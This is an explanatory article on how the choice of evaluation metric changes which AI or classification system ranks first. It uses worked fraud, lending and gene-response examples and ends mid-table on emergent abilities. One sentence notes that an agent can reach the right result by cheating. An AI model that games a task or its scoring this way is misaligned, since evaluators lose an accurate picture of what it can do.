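# How the choice of metric changes which AI system looks best, and what AI metrics measure

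## What a metric does between a system's output and its rank

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI system's outputs on a test into a number. People rank systems by that number, and two reasonable metrics can put different systems first even when applied to the same outputs. Rankings influence which models organisations buy and where research money goes, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They also matter for safety. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the risk of cyber misuse as one reason to evaluate a model.

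### From outputs to a ranking

A benchmark supplies test items and a metric for scoring them. Each system answers every item. The evaluator compares each answer with a reference answer, the label or solution that the benchmark treats as correct, and records an item score, often 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When answers can't be scored by exact match, as with essays, a person or another model judges how good they are. The evaluator then combines each system's item scores into one aggregate and ranks the systems by their aggregates. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) writes system j's score on item i as s_ij, defines the system's aggregate as the plain average of its scores over all n items, and ranks the systems by those averages.

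Turning a system's outputs into a rank discards information. An average doesn't show which items the system failed, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are. For example, scores of 80.1, 80.0 and 55 produce the same order as 90, 70 and 50.

The evaluator usually wants to know about a construct rather than the average itself. A construct is a quality, such as mathematical reasoning or usefulness, that nobody can observe directly, so the metric stands in for it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. A score can be perfectly repeatable and still lack validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* imagines a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose items came from a tutorial site that the top models had in their training data. Its scores measure memory of particular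 solutions.

Diaz and Madaio (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that, because every metric is an imperfect proxy, two metrics can each agree fairly well with the construct and still disagree with each other. Two metrics can therefore rank systems in opposite orders without either being a bad metric.

### A worked example with two systems

The disagreement is easiest to see in a yes-or-no task, such as flagging fraudulent payments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent (the positive cases). System A finds 90 of the frauds and raises 60 false alarms, while System B finds 70 and raises 10. Comparing each system's predictions with the truth gives four counts, which make up its confusion matrix. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes a metric as a statistic that reduces this matrix to a single number, and concludes that a perfect metric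 cannot exist because the reduction always loses information.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found (true positives) | 90 | 70 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 60 | 10 |
| Honest payments passed (true negatives) | 840 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | **96.0%** |
| Precision | 60.0% | **87.5%** |
| Recall | **90.0%** | 70.0% |
| Recall on the negative class | 93.3% | **98.9%** |
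| Mean of the two class recalls | **91.7%** | 84.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right, which for A is (90 + 840) / 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, which for A is 90 / 150. Recall is the share of positive cases that the system flags. Recall for the negative class is the share of honest payments that the system lets through. The last row shows the average of the two recalls, which Opitz calls macro recall.

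B leads by 3.0 points on accuracy, but A leads by 7.2 points on the mean of the class recalls. Every row is computed from the same 2,000 verdicts by the two systems.

The systems' ranking changes because each metric counts errors differently. Accuracy depends only on the total number of errors, 70 for A and 40 for B. It does not distinguish a miss from a false alarm, as Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, a survey of 200 research papers. Precision does not count misses, and recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every payment would score 100% on recall. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that where negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1, a rule that always answers "negative" is 99.9% accurate but finds no positives.

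Which count matters most depends on what the system is used for. In an example from the International Network's guide, an employer using a hiring tool would prioritize recall if they feared missing strong candidates, or precision if they wanted to filter out underqualified applicants.

### The switch point

We can choose between A and B by comparing the harm done by a miss with the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a miss does as much harm as c false alarms. A's errors then do as much harm as 10c + 60 false alarms, and B's do as much as 30c + 10. The two totals are equal when 20c = 50, so the switch point is c = 2.5. B is the better system when c is below 2.5, and A is better when it is above.

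Using accuracy amounts to setting c at 1, since every error lowers it by the same amount. Using the mean of the class recalls amounts to setting c at 9. There are nine honest payments for each fraud, so one miss takes 1/100 off the recall for frauds, while one false alarm takes only 1/900 off the recall for honest payments. Each metric thus gives a miss a weight that its formula does not show, and the two weights lie on opposite sides of 2.5. Researchers seem to choose this weight without much thought. Opitz collected the reasons papers give for their choice of metric and found mostly short remarks, such as that the labels are imbalanced. Imbalance in the data does not establish that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

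Provost and Fawcett state the general condition. Two classifiers cost the same when

Two systems with different false-alarm rates have the same expected cost when (difference in recall) / (difference in false-alarm rate) = (cost of a false alarm × share of negatives) / (cost of a miss × share of positives).

For A and B, the left side is 0.20 / 0.0556, or 3.6, and the right side is 9/c, so c is again 2.5. The switch point rises as positives become rarer. If both systems kept their recall and false-alarm rate in a population with 999 honest payments for each fraud, A would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 277.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

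### When no metric can reverse the order

Some pairs have no switch point. If A had found its 90 frauds with only 10 false alarms, its errors would cost 10c + 10 against B's 30c + 10, so A would cost less whenever a miss cost anything. In Provost and Fawcett's term, A would dominate B.

The same argument applies beyond two kinds of error, to any set of components on which an evaluator compares two systems, such as error counts, tasks, speed and price. If one system is at least as good as the other on every component, no metric that rewards each component can rank it lower. Opitz calls the matching requirement for classification metrics monotonicity, meaning that a correct prediction must never lower the score and a wrong one must never raise it. If each system is strictly better on some component, the evaluator can make either one win by putting nearly all the weight on a component where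 it leads.

With three or more systems, one can fail to be the best at any cost ratio even though no single rival dominates it. For example, neither A nor B dominates a system C that finds 75 frauds with 50 false alarms, since C raises fewer false alarms than A and finds more frauds than B. C's errors cost 25c + 50, which beats A only if c is below 0.67 and beats B only if c is above 8, so C is not the best of the three at any value of c. Provost and Fawcett give a general test, which plots every classifier by its false-alarm rate and its recall and draws the tightest convex outline around the points. Only classifiers on the upper-left edge of that outline can be best under some combination of costs and class sizes, so an evaluator can discard the rest without knowing the costs.

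Many systems may still remain on the edge. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Understanding Performances of Two-Class Classifiers* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) uses a family of scores in which the evaluator chooses how much importance to give each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The family includes accuracy, precision, recall and F1, a common compromise between precision and recall. When the team plotted 74 image-labelling models by recall and false-alarm rate, they found it extremely hard to identify a single best or worst model from the plot.

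### Reversal is not the same as noise

A rank reversal is a change in which of two systems ranks higher, caused by a change in scoring and not in the systems. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) states the condition for a reversal in terms of the margin, which is one system's score minus the other's. A new way of scoring reverses the pair only if it moves the margin against the current leader by more than the current lead, so narrow leads can be reversed by much smaller shifts. When the metric changes from accuracy to the mean of the class recalls, A's margin over B moves from −3.0 to +7.2 points, a shift of 10.2 points that exceeds B's original lead of 3.0.

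Rankings also change because a benchmark is only a sample of possible items, and a different sample would give different scores. Evaluators need to distinguish this sampling noise from reversal. Noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, but adding items doesn't resolve a disagreement between metrics. On 100,000 payments with the same error rates, B would still lead on accuracy and A on the mean of the class recalls. Even with 1,000 payments, noise is unlikely to explain either lead. If the two systems never err on the same payment, which makes the comparison noisiest, B's lead on accuracy is still about 2.9 standard errors and A's lead on the other metric about 2.4 (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

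On public leaderboards, noise is often large compared with the gaps between models' scores. Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models and two shared the lead at 79.2%. They drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks, with repeats allowed, and re-ranked all the models on each sample. The two leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of coming first, and the third-placed model had a 26.4% chance. Each sample contained a little over half as many tasks as the benchmark, which the method requires to handle near-ties. Smaller samples are noisier, so these figures probably overstate the uncertainty where models really differ. Still, the gaps are small. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and the team estimates that luck alone adds 0.9 points to a leader's score.

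Other comparisons have a clear winner. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds benchmarks from records of AI agents in real use, tested nine models on 107 such benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.2 points above the next model and came first in 99.9% of redraws. The next four models finished significantly ahead of the last four, but the differences between neighbouring models within each group were not significant. Neighbouring ranks can also be uncertain on leaderboards that use a model as judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ten-model ranking differed by no more than the noise, and traced this mainly to the choice of prompts, not to the judge's own inconsistency.

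The amount of noise in a comparison depends on what the evaluator treats as a random sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on this fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same pattern for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The models had a clear order when they treated each answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger pool, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. They add that a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice,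 and suggest that evaluators count two models as equivalent if they differ by less than a fixed margin, such as two percentage points.

### Counting reversed pairs

To measure how far two metrics disagree across a set of systems, researchers compute a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau, for example, takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n systems. If one metric orders four systems P, Q, R, S and another orders them Q, P, R, S, one of the six pairs is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

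Spearman's rho is based on how far each system moves between the two rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is a system's change of position and n is the number of systems. For the same two rankings, rho is 0.80. Squaring d gives large moves extra weight. If P drops from first to last and the others each rise one place, tau is 0 and rho is −0.2. Both formulas assume that no systems tie, but tau-b, a variant of tau, adjusts for ties.

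*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) uses tau-b in this way to compare how different metrics rank models that predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. Two of the metrics agreed when the evaluation covered 50 genes but gradually diverged as that number changed, so metrics that agree on one version of a test may disagree on another.

Neither coefficient shows where in the ranking the disagreement lies. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If two metrics order every pair the same way except the top two systems, tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.99, even though the metrics rank different systems first. Coefficients this high are reassuring to someone narrowing the field from ten to five, but a buyer who will take only one system learns little from them.

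## Weighing different kinds of error

In the fraud example, a miss weighs as much as one false alarm under accuracy and as much as nine under the mean of the class recalls. Both weights stay the same whatever else the system gets wrong. In most other popular metrics, the weight of an error depends on the rest of the confusion matrix, so an evaluator has to work it out case by case.

### Macro recall and the two macro F1s

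Macro recall, the mean of the class recalls, extends to any number of classes:

macro recall = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

Here n is the number of classes and R_i is the recall for class i. Each additional error on class i lowers macro recall by 1/(n × the number of items in class i), so errors on rare classes lower it more. Opitz shows that macro recall equals the accuracy a system would have if every class were equally common. In his betting interpretation, a gambler who stakes one coin on each of the system's answers, at fair odds, makes a profit only if macro recall is above 1/n.

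Macro F1 was the most common metric in the contests that Opitz surveyed. For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use two different formulas to extend it to several classes:

- Averaged F1 computes F1 for each class and takes the mean.
- F1 of averages takes the mean precision and the mean recall over all classes, then computes one F1 from those two means.

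Averaged F1 and F1 of averages agree when precision equals recall within every class. Otherwise F1 of averages is higher, by as much as 0.5. Suppose a system labels all 100 items of class a correctly, but also labels 10,000 of the 10,100 items in class b as a, so that only 2% of its answers are right. Class a then has perfect recall and 1% precision, and class b has perfect precision and 1% recall. F1 is 0.02 for each class, so averaged F1 is also 0.02. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so F1 of averages is 0.505.

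The choice of macro F1 formula can also reverse a ranking. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, shifting a classifier's errors towards one class raised its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. Opitz later cited a team in a 2023 contest that tuned its system on one formula without knowing that the organisers were using the other.

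### Kappa and the Matthews correlation

Cohen's kappa compares a system's accuracy with the accuracy it could expect by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

To find the chance term, the evaluator multiplies each class's share of the items by its share of the system's answers and adds up the products. System A in the fraud example flags 15% of payments when 10% are fraudulent, so its chance term is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Its accuracy is 0.93, so its kappa is (0.93 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.68.

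For two classes, the Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true labels, coded as 0 and 1. Its general formula has the same numerator as kappa but a different denominator. On both metrics, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | **91.7%** | 84.4% |
| Averaged F1 | 84.0% | **87.8%** |
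| F1 of averages | 85.1% | **88.1%** |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | **0.76** |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | **0.76** |

Macro recall is the only one of the five metrics that ranks A higher. That may surprise researchers who choose macro F1 because, in the words of one paper that Opitz quotes, "all class labels have equal weight in the final score". One more miss lowers averaged F1 as much as 1.6 more false alarms would, starting from A's results, or 1.5 starting from B's. Both figures are well below the switch point of 2.5, so averaged F1 gives the same ranking as accuracy here. Frauds count for half of the score, but each false alarm lowers the precision of that small class, so false alarms also lower the score considerably.

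### Five properties of a classification metric

Opitz compares metrics by which of five properties they have. Monotonicity means that a wrong answer can't raise the score. A class-sensitive metric can give different weights to answers on different classes. A class-decomposable metric is a plain average of one score per class. Prevalence invariance means that the score doesn't change when a class becomes more or less common, as long as the system's error rates within each class stay the same. Chance correction means that random guessing can't score above a limit that depends only on the number of classes.

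| | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Averaged F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| F1 weighted by class size | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Matthews correlation | no | yes | no | no | yes |

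Prevalence invariance matters when the test set and the real population have different mixes of classes. If the number of honest payments doubled and A kept the same false-alarm rate, its macro recall would stay at 91.7%, but its averaged F1 would fall from 84.0% to 77.2%.

The failures of monotonicity are stranger, because a wrong answer can raise the score. Suppose ten items include eight from class a, one from b and one from c. A system that always answers a has an accuracy of 80%, a chance term of 80% and a kappa of 0. If the system then wrongly labels an eleventh item, from class c, as b, its accuracy falls to 73%. But the chance term falls further, to 67%, because the system's answers are more varied, and kappa rises to 0.175.

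This can change the order of systems in a ranking, even though they all answer the same items. On the same eleven items, a system that always answers "a" also gets eight right and scores 0. The two systems fail on the same three items, but one ranks higher on kappa because it gave a different wrong label to one of those items.

Macro recall has all five properties, but its weights come from the class sizes, not from the harm errors do. Opitz suggests reporting accuracy alongside macro recall, and naming several winners when there is no good case for a single metric.

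### A sentiment contest, scored again

To test how much the choice of metric matters, Opitz used a 2017 contest in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It was part of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests (shared tasks). The organisers ranked the systems by macro recall. The two that Opitz labels A and B (unrelated to the fraud systems) tied for first, and System E came fifth.

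| | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro recall | **68.1** | **68.1** | 66.9 |
| Accuracy | 65.1 | 65.8 | **66.4** |
| Averaged F1 | 65.4 | **66.0** | **66.0** |
| F1 of averages | 66.8 | **67.8** | 66.1 |
| Kappa × 100 | 46.5 | **47.3** | 47.0 |
| Recall on the system's weakest class | 51.2 | 51.4 | **64.0** |

E had the highest accuracy of the eight leading systems, and its recall varied much less between classes than B's. B recognised 88% of one class and 51% of another, while E recognised between 64% and 70% of each of the three classes. A user who doesn't know what mix of tweets to expect might reasonably prefer E. The two macro F1s differ here too, with B and E tied on one and B ahead by 1.7 points on the other.

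These gaps are small, and Opitz accepts that the organisers had chosen their metric with care, but he found less care elsewhere. He read the overview papers of 42 SemEval classification contests from a five-year period, and only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. He reports that 10.9% gave a sensible argument for choosing it, which is probably a misprint for 11.9%, since his other figures leave five of the 42 papers. Another 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the classes were imbalanced, and 73.8% gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard".

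### Scores that need no threshold

All the metrics so far require a decision on each item. Many classifiers instead produce a score, such as a probability of fraud, and the user chooses a threshold above which to act. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, lets an evaluator compare such classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

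Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, gives an example of how this can mislead. A lender has ten applicants, five of whom would repay. Models X and Y each rank the applicants from safest to riskiest. Model X ranks the repayer above the defaulter in 20 of the 25 possible repayer-defaulter pairs, for an AUC of 0.80, and model Y does so in 18, for an AUC of 0.72. The table shows how many approved applicants would repay if the lender approved those at the top of each list.

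| Loans made | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | **4** | **5** | **5** | 5 |
| Repaid, model Y | 1 | **2** | **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A lender with money for three loans should use model Y, because the three applicants it ranks highest would all repay. Model X has the higher AUC because it orders the lower half of the list better, but this lender won't lend to anyone in that half.

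Baranovski explains the result with the Youden index, which is the share of positives that a threshold selects minus the share of negatives it selects. AUC equals one half plus the average of this index over all the shares of applicants that a lender might approve, so approving the top 10% counts as much as approving the top 80%. The Youden index also equals twice macro recall minus one. AUC therefore requires no choice of threshold, but at each threshold it weights the two kinds of error as macro recall does.

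### Hand's objection to AUC

In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that AUC has a deeper fault, in that it weighs misses against false alarms differently for different models. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) restates the argument. Suppose a user knows how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm and sets the threshold that minimises the total harm. Each threshold on the curve is then the best choice for some ratio of harms, so averaging over thresholds means averaging over these ratios. But AUC gives more weight to thresholds where many items have their scores, and every model spreads its scores differently. In Baranovski's illustration, a lender who requires a 90% chance of repayment might approve 60% of applicants under one model and 40% under another. Two models' AUCs therefore weight the ratios differently. Hand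 and Anagnostopoulos call this nonsensical, because the relative harm of the two errors depends on the problem, not on the classifier being tested.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies one distribution of cost ratios, chosen by the researcher, to every model. This removes the inconsistency, but the researcher still has to justify the choice. Hand and Anagnostopoulos advise reporting the measure twice, once with a distribution that reflects the researcher's own view of the costs and once with a standard default. The default they propose centres on the ratio of the class sizes. With nine honest payments for each fraud, it gives the most weight to the case where missing a fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Macro recall uses the same weight, so this default needs the same defence. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the H measure's distributional assumptions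 as arbitrary.

Another reply accepts Hand's mathematics but disputes his assumption about how people set thresholds. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, point out that a model has no expected loss until someone specifies a rule for turning its scores into decisions. Hand assumes that users always find the threshold that minimizes expected loss. They might instead decide what share of cases to flag, and flag a larger share when misses are more serious. Suppose they set that share equal to the loss from a miss divided by the combined loss from a miss and a false alarm. If all values of that fraction are equally likely, expected loss depends on the model only through its AUC, and falls as AUC rises.

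Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with a naive Bayes model (a simple probability model) and a decision tree. The naive Bayes model has the better AUC, 0.79 to 0.67, but the tree has the better Brier score, 0.24 to 0.33. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
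|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | **0.375** |
| By treating scores as true probabilities | 0.328 | **0.231** |
| By flagging a share of cases that depends on the costs | **0.188** | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases well, but its scores are poor probabilities. It does badly for users who treat the scores as probabilities, but has the lowest loss in the table for users who rely only on the ranking. Each metric leads to the right choice of model for one kind of user.

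Baranovski's November 2026 paper finds that both sides are right about different questions. AUC treats every model alike when interpreted as a measure of ordering, because it gives equal weight to every share of cases selected, but not when interpreted as an average over costs. He recommends that a user with a settled policy, such as approving everyone above a certain score, compare models by the Youden index under that policy. This fits the lender with three loans to make. The index still gives the two classes equal weight overall, and Baranovski notes that this implies a cost ratio that depends on how common the positives are.

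In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) choose between metrics according to the kind of decision being made. They find that AUC suits a user who has a fixed number of places to fill, such as intensive-care beds, but doesn't yet know that number. When the user can decide each case separately, they prefer the Brier score, which averages the harm from errors evenly over all ratios of harm between false positives and false negatives. They also used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or similar measures.

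### Net benefit

Medical researchers often want a metric that states the cost ratio openly. Net benefit does this through the threshold probability t, the lowest risk at which the user would act:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of cases. A doctor who would treat anyone with at least a 10% risk is in effect willing to treat nine people needlessly to treat one who needs it, so net benefit subtracts 1/9 of a true positive for each false positive. In the fraud example, if each system's flags stay the same as t changes, A has the higher net benefit at t = 10% (0.083, compared with 0.069 for B), and B has the higher one at t = 50% (0.06, compared with 0.03 for A). They tie at t = 28.6%, which is the switch point of 2.5 expressed as a probability.

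Researchers usually plot net benefit against t and call the plot a decision curve. It commonly includes lines for treating everyone and for treating no one, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes. A model that falls below either line at a doctor's threshold is worse than using no model.

AUC is only a loose guide to net benefit. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) shows that, on a fixed grid of thresholds, a higher AUC raises the upper bound on the area under the net benefit curve but does not change the lower bound. A model with an excellent AUC can therefore still be of little use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, lists AUC as essential, along with net benefit and a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with actual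 rates. It advises against using accuracy and F1 for most clinical thresholds.

Doctors often disagree, though, about which threshold t to use. Flores and colleagues examine tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Guidelines and studies recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. An ordinary Brier score or log loss (a similar measure that puts more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%) averages over every threshold up to 100%, including many that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues restrict the average to a plausible range and apply it to four models. Two use logistic regression, one with breast density as an input and one without. The other two use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the team adjusted one of them to perform well near a 2% threshold.

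| | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.601 | **0.606** | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Log loss, all thresholds (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.156 | **0.155** | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% (lower is better) | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | **0.0123** |

Each row has a different winner. The leads in the first two rows are tiny, while the adjusted model leads by about 20% in the last. That lead is expected, because the model was built for this range, but someone choosing by overall log loss would have ranked the model last and discarded it.

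Flores and colleagues average the harm from errors rather than net benefit, because net benefit holds the value of a correct treatment constant as t changes. But patients who disagree about how bad the side effects are will also disagree about how much good the treatment does them.

### Weighing errors in numerical predictions

When a system predicts quantities, the usual metric is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. If each prediction has many components, the evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each component.

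Suppose a drug strongly changes one gene out of ten. A cautious model misses the changed gene by 2 units and gets the other nine exactly right. A bolder model misses the changed gene by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.8. If every gene has equal weight, the cautious model has the lower mean squared error, 0.40 versus 0.60. If the changed gene gets half the total weight, the bolder model has the lower error, 0.45 versus 2.00. The models tie when the changed gene gets about 15% of the weight.

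Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, found this effect in a contest to predict how human immune cells respond to unfamiliar drugs. Their data covered 14,026 compounds and 12,995 genes. They tested each model on compounds whose core chemical structure did not appear in its training data. They did not have the contest's official weights at first, so they made a substitute that gave more weight to genes whose activity varies little. The official weights were different for each compound and were higher for the genes that compound changes most.

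| Model | Error with stand-in weights (rank) | Error with official weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on chemical descriptors | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network that also uses similarity to known compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average response of the most similar known compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Ridge regression on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
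| Ridge regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Average response of all training compounds | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

A ridge regression model based on molecular fingerprints, which are strings of bits that record which substructures a molecule contains, fell from first to fifth when the metric gave more weight to the genes that a compound changes. Ridge regression is a linear method that penalises large coefficients, which pulls its predictions towards the average. Bisht and Agarwal attribute the drop to these smooth predictions, which suit steady genes but understate a drug's particular effects.

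The study describes the two rankings as almost reversed, which overstates the change. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau between them are both +0.2, and the average of all training compounds does poorly on each. The first metric was the study's own substitute, so the result doesn't show two established metrics in conflict. Computing time limited the tests of the neural networks under the official weights to two of the five divisions of the data, so the change of weights wasn't quite the only difference between the columns. The fingerprint model's fall is still well supported. Over 5,611 held-out compounds, the second network in the table beat it by 0.012, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.014.

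### Do simple models beat deep ones?

The result bears on a dispute about models that predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. As Bisht and Agarwal recount, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported in 2025 that five large pretrained models and two other deep-learning models failed to beat deliberately simple baselines. For alterations absent from the training data, the deep models did no better than predicting the average response. Mejia and colleagues replied that the metrics were at fault. They argued that unweighted errors reward a model for predicting nearly the same response every time, and that the average-response baseline falls behind once the metric gives more weight to the genes that really change. Miller and colleagues supported them with a comparison across 14 datasets and 13 metrics.

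The reply is persuasive for someone looking for a drug's effects, who has little interest in the genes that don't change. Bisht and Agarwal's figures support it, though the advantage they show is modest. With the official weights, their best neural network's error is 8% lower than the average response's and less than 3% lower than the better ridge model's.

Giving more weight to changed genes creates another problem, because the evaluator must decide which genes count as changed. In October 2026, *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* examined this decision with eight methods on six datasets. Two of its metrics compare the genes that a model predicts will change most with those that did. Overlap sets the length of both lists to the number of genes that changed significantly in the experiment, while Precision uses the number that the model predicts will change significantly.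 Both metrics cap the length at the same limit. With a limit of 50 genes, they ranked the methods similarly, with a tau-b of 0.83. With a limit of 4,000, tau-b was 0.03, which means the rankings had almost no agreement. Agreement between mean squared error and Pearson correlation, which score the predicted sizes of the changes, fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

The cause was largely an error in the scoring procedure. Many models predict one profile for each altered gene, but the significance test requires measurements from many cells, so the standard software copies the profile once for every cell. The test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. As a result, 67% of all predicted changes counted as significant, compared with 69% for a baseline that predicts an unaltered cell. Precision therefore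 included genes far down the predicted list, while Overlap stopped once there were no more genes that really changed. Moving from the 50-gene limit to the largest one changed the winner on Precision in 87% of comparisons.

Kappa and macro recall rank the methods differently because they weight errors differently, and a user can choose between them by deciding which errors matter. But no view about which errors matter would justify Precision's ranking at 4,000 genes. To reduce the problem, the team compared the methods only at 50, 100 and 200 genes, where the predicted changes are largest and most likely to be real. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a database of known gene functions came first on three of the four metrics, and a random forest that used features from a large pretrained model came first on the fourth. Both did better than the two deep-learning models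 in the test and the linear model that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found hard to beat. The team suspects that the linear model did well in the earlier work partly because that study scored the 1,000 most active genes, whether or not they had changed.

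## Scoring language models: partial credit, abstention, repeated attempts and cost

The metrics described so far suit systems that give one short answer to every item. A language model may get most of a long answer right, decline to answer, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It also costs money to run, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) can reach the right result by cheating. An evaluator has to decide how the score should account for each of these, and each decision can change which model ranks first.

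### Partial credit

Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Partial credit scores the share of steps the model gets right, which averages p. Exact match gives a point only when every step is right, so it averages p^L. On ten-step tasks, a model with p = 0.9 averages 90% with partial credit and 35% on exact match.

If every model's errors were independent in this way, the two metrics would always rank models in the same order, because p^L rises with p. The order can change when one model's errors are spread across all the tasks and another's are concentrated in some of them. Suppose model A gets 90% of steps right, with its errors spread independently over all the tasks. Model B gets every step right on 60% of the tasks but only half of the steps right on the others. B's partial credit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, so A leads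 by 10 points. On exact match, B leads by 60% to 35%.

A is better for an editor who can quickly correct a wrong step, while B is better for someone who has to throw away any answer that contains a mistake. The ranking on exact match also depends on the length of the tasks. If B completed 60% of tasks at any length, A would lead on four-step tasks (66%) but not on five-step tasks (59%).

All-or-nothing scoring can also make a small difference look large. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, credits a task only when the response meets all its criteria. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. The benchmark has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. If every task had 13 equally hard and independent criteria, a model would need to meet 92% of criteria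 across all tasks to reach the higher score and 90% to reach the lower one. A gap of 2 points in criteria met would then become a gap of 7 points in the score. This is only an illustration, because real criteria for one document are unlikely to be independent.

### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Exact match is also central to a dispute about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if models perform no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then improve sharply.

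Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharp rises might come from the metric. The formula p^L shows how. Suppose six models, each larger than the last, improve almost evenly at single steps:

| Model, smallest to largest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
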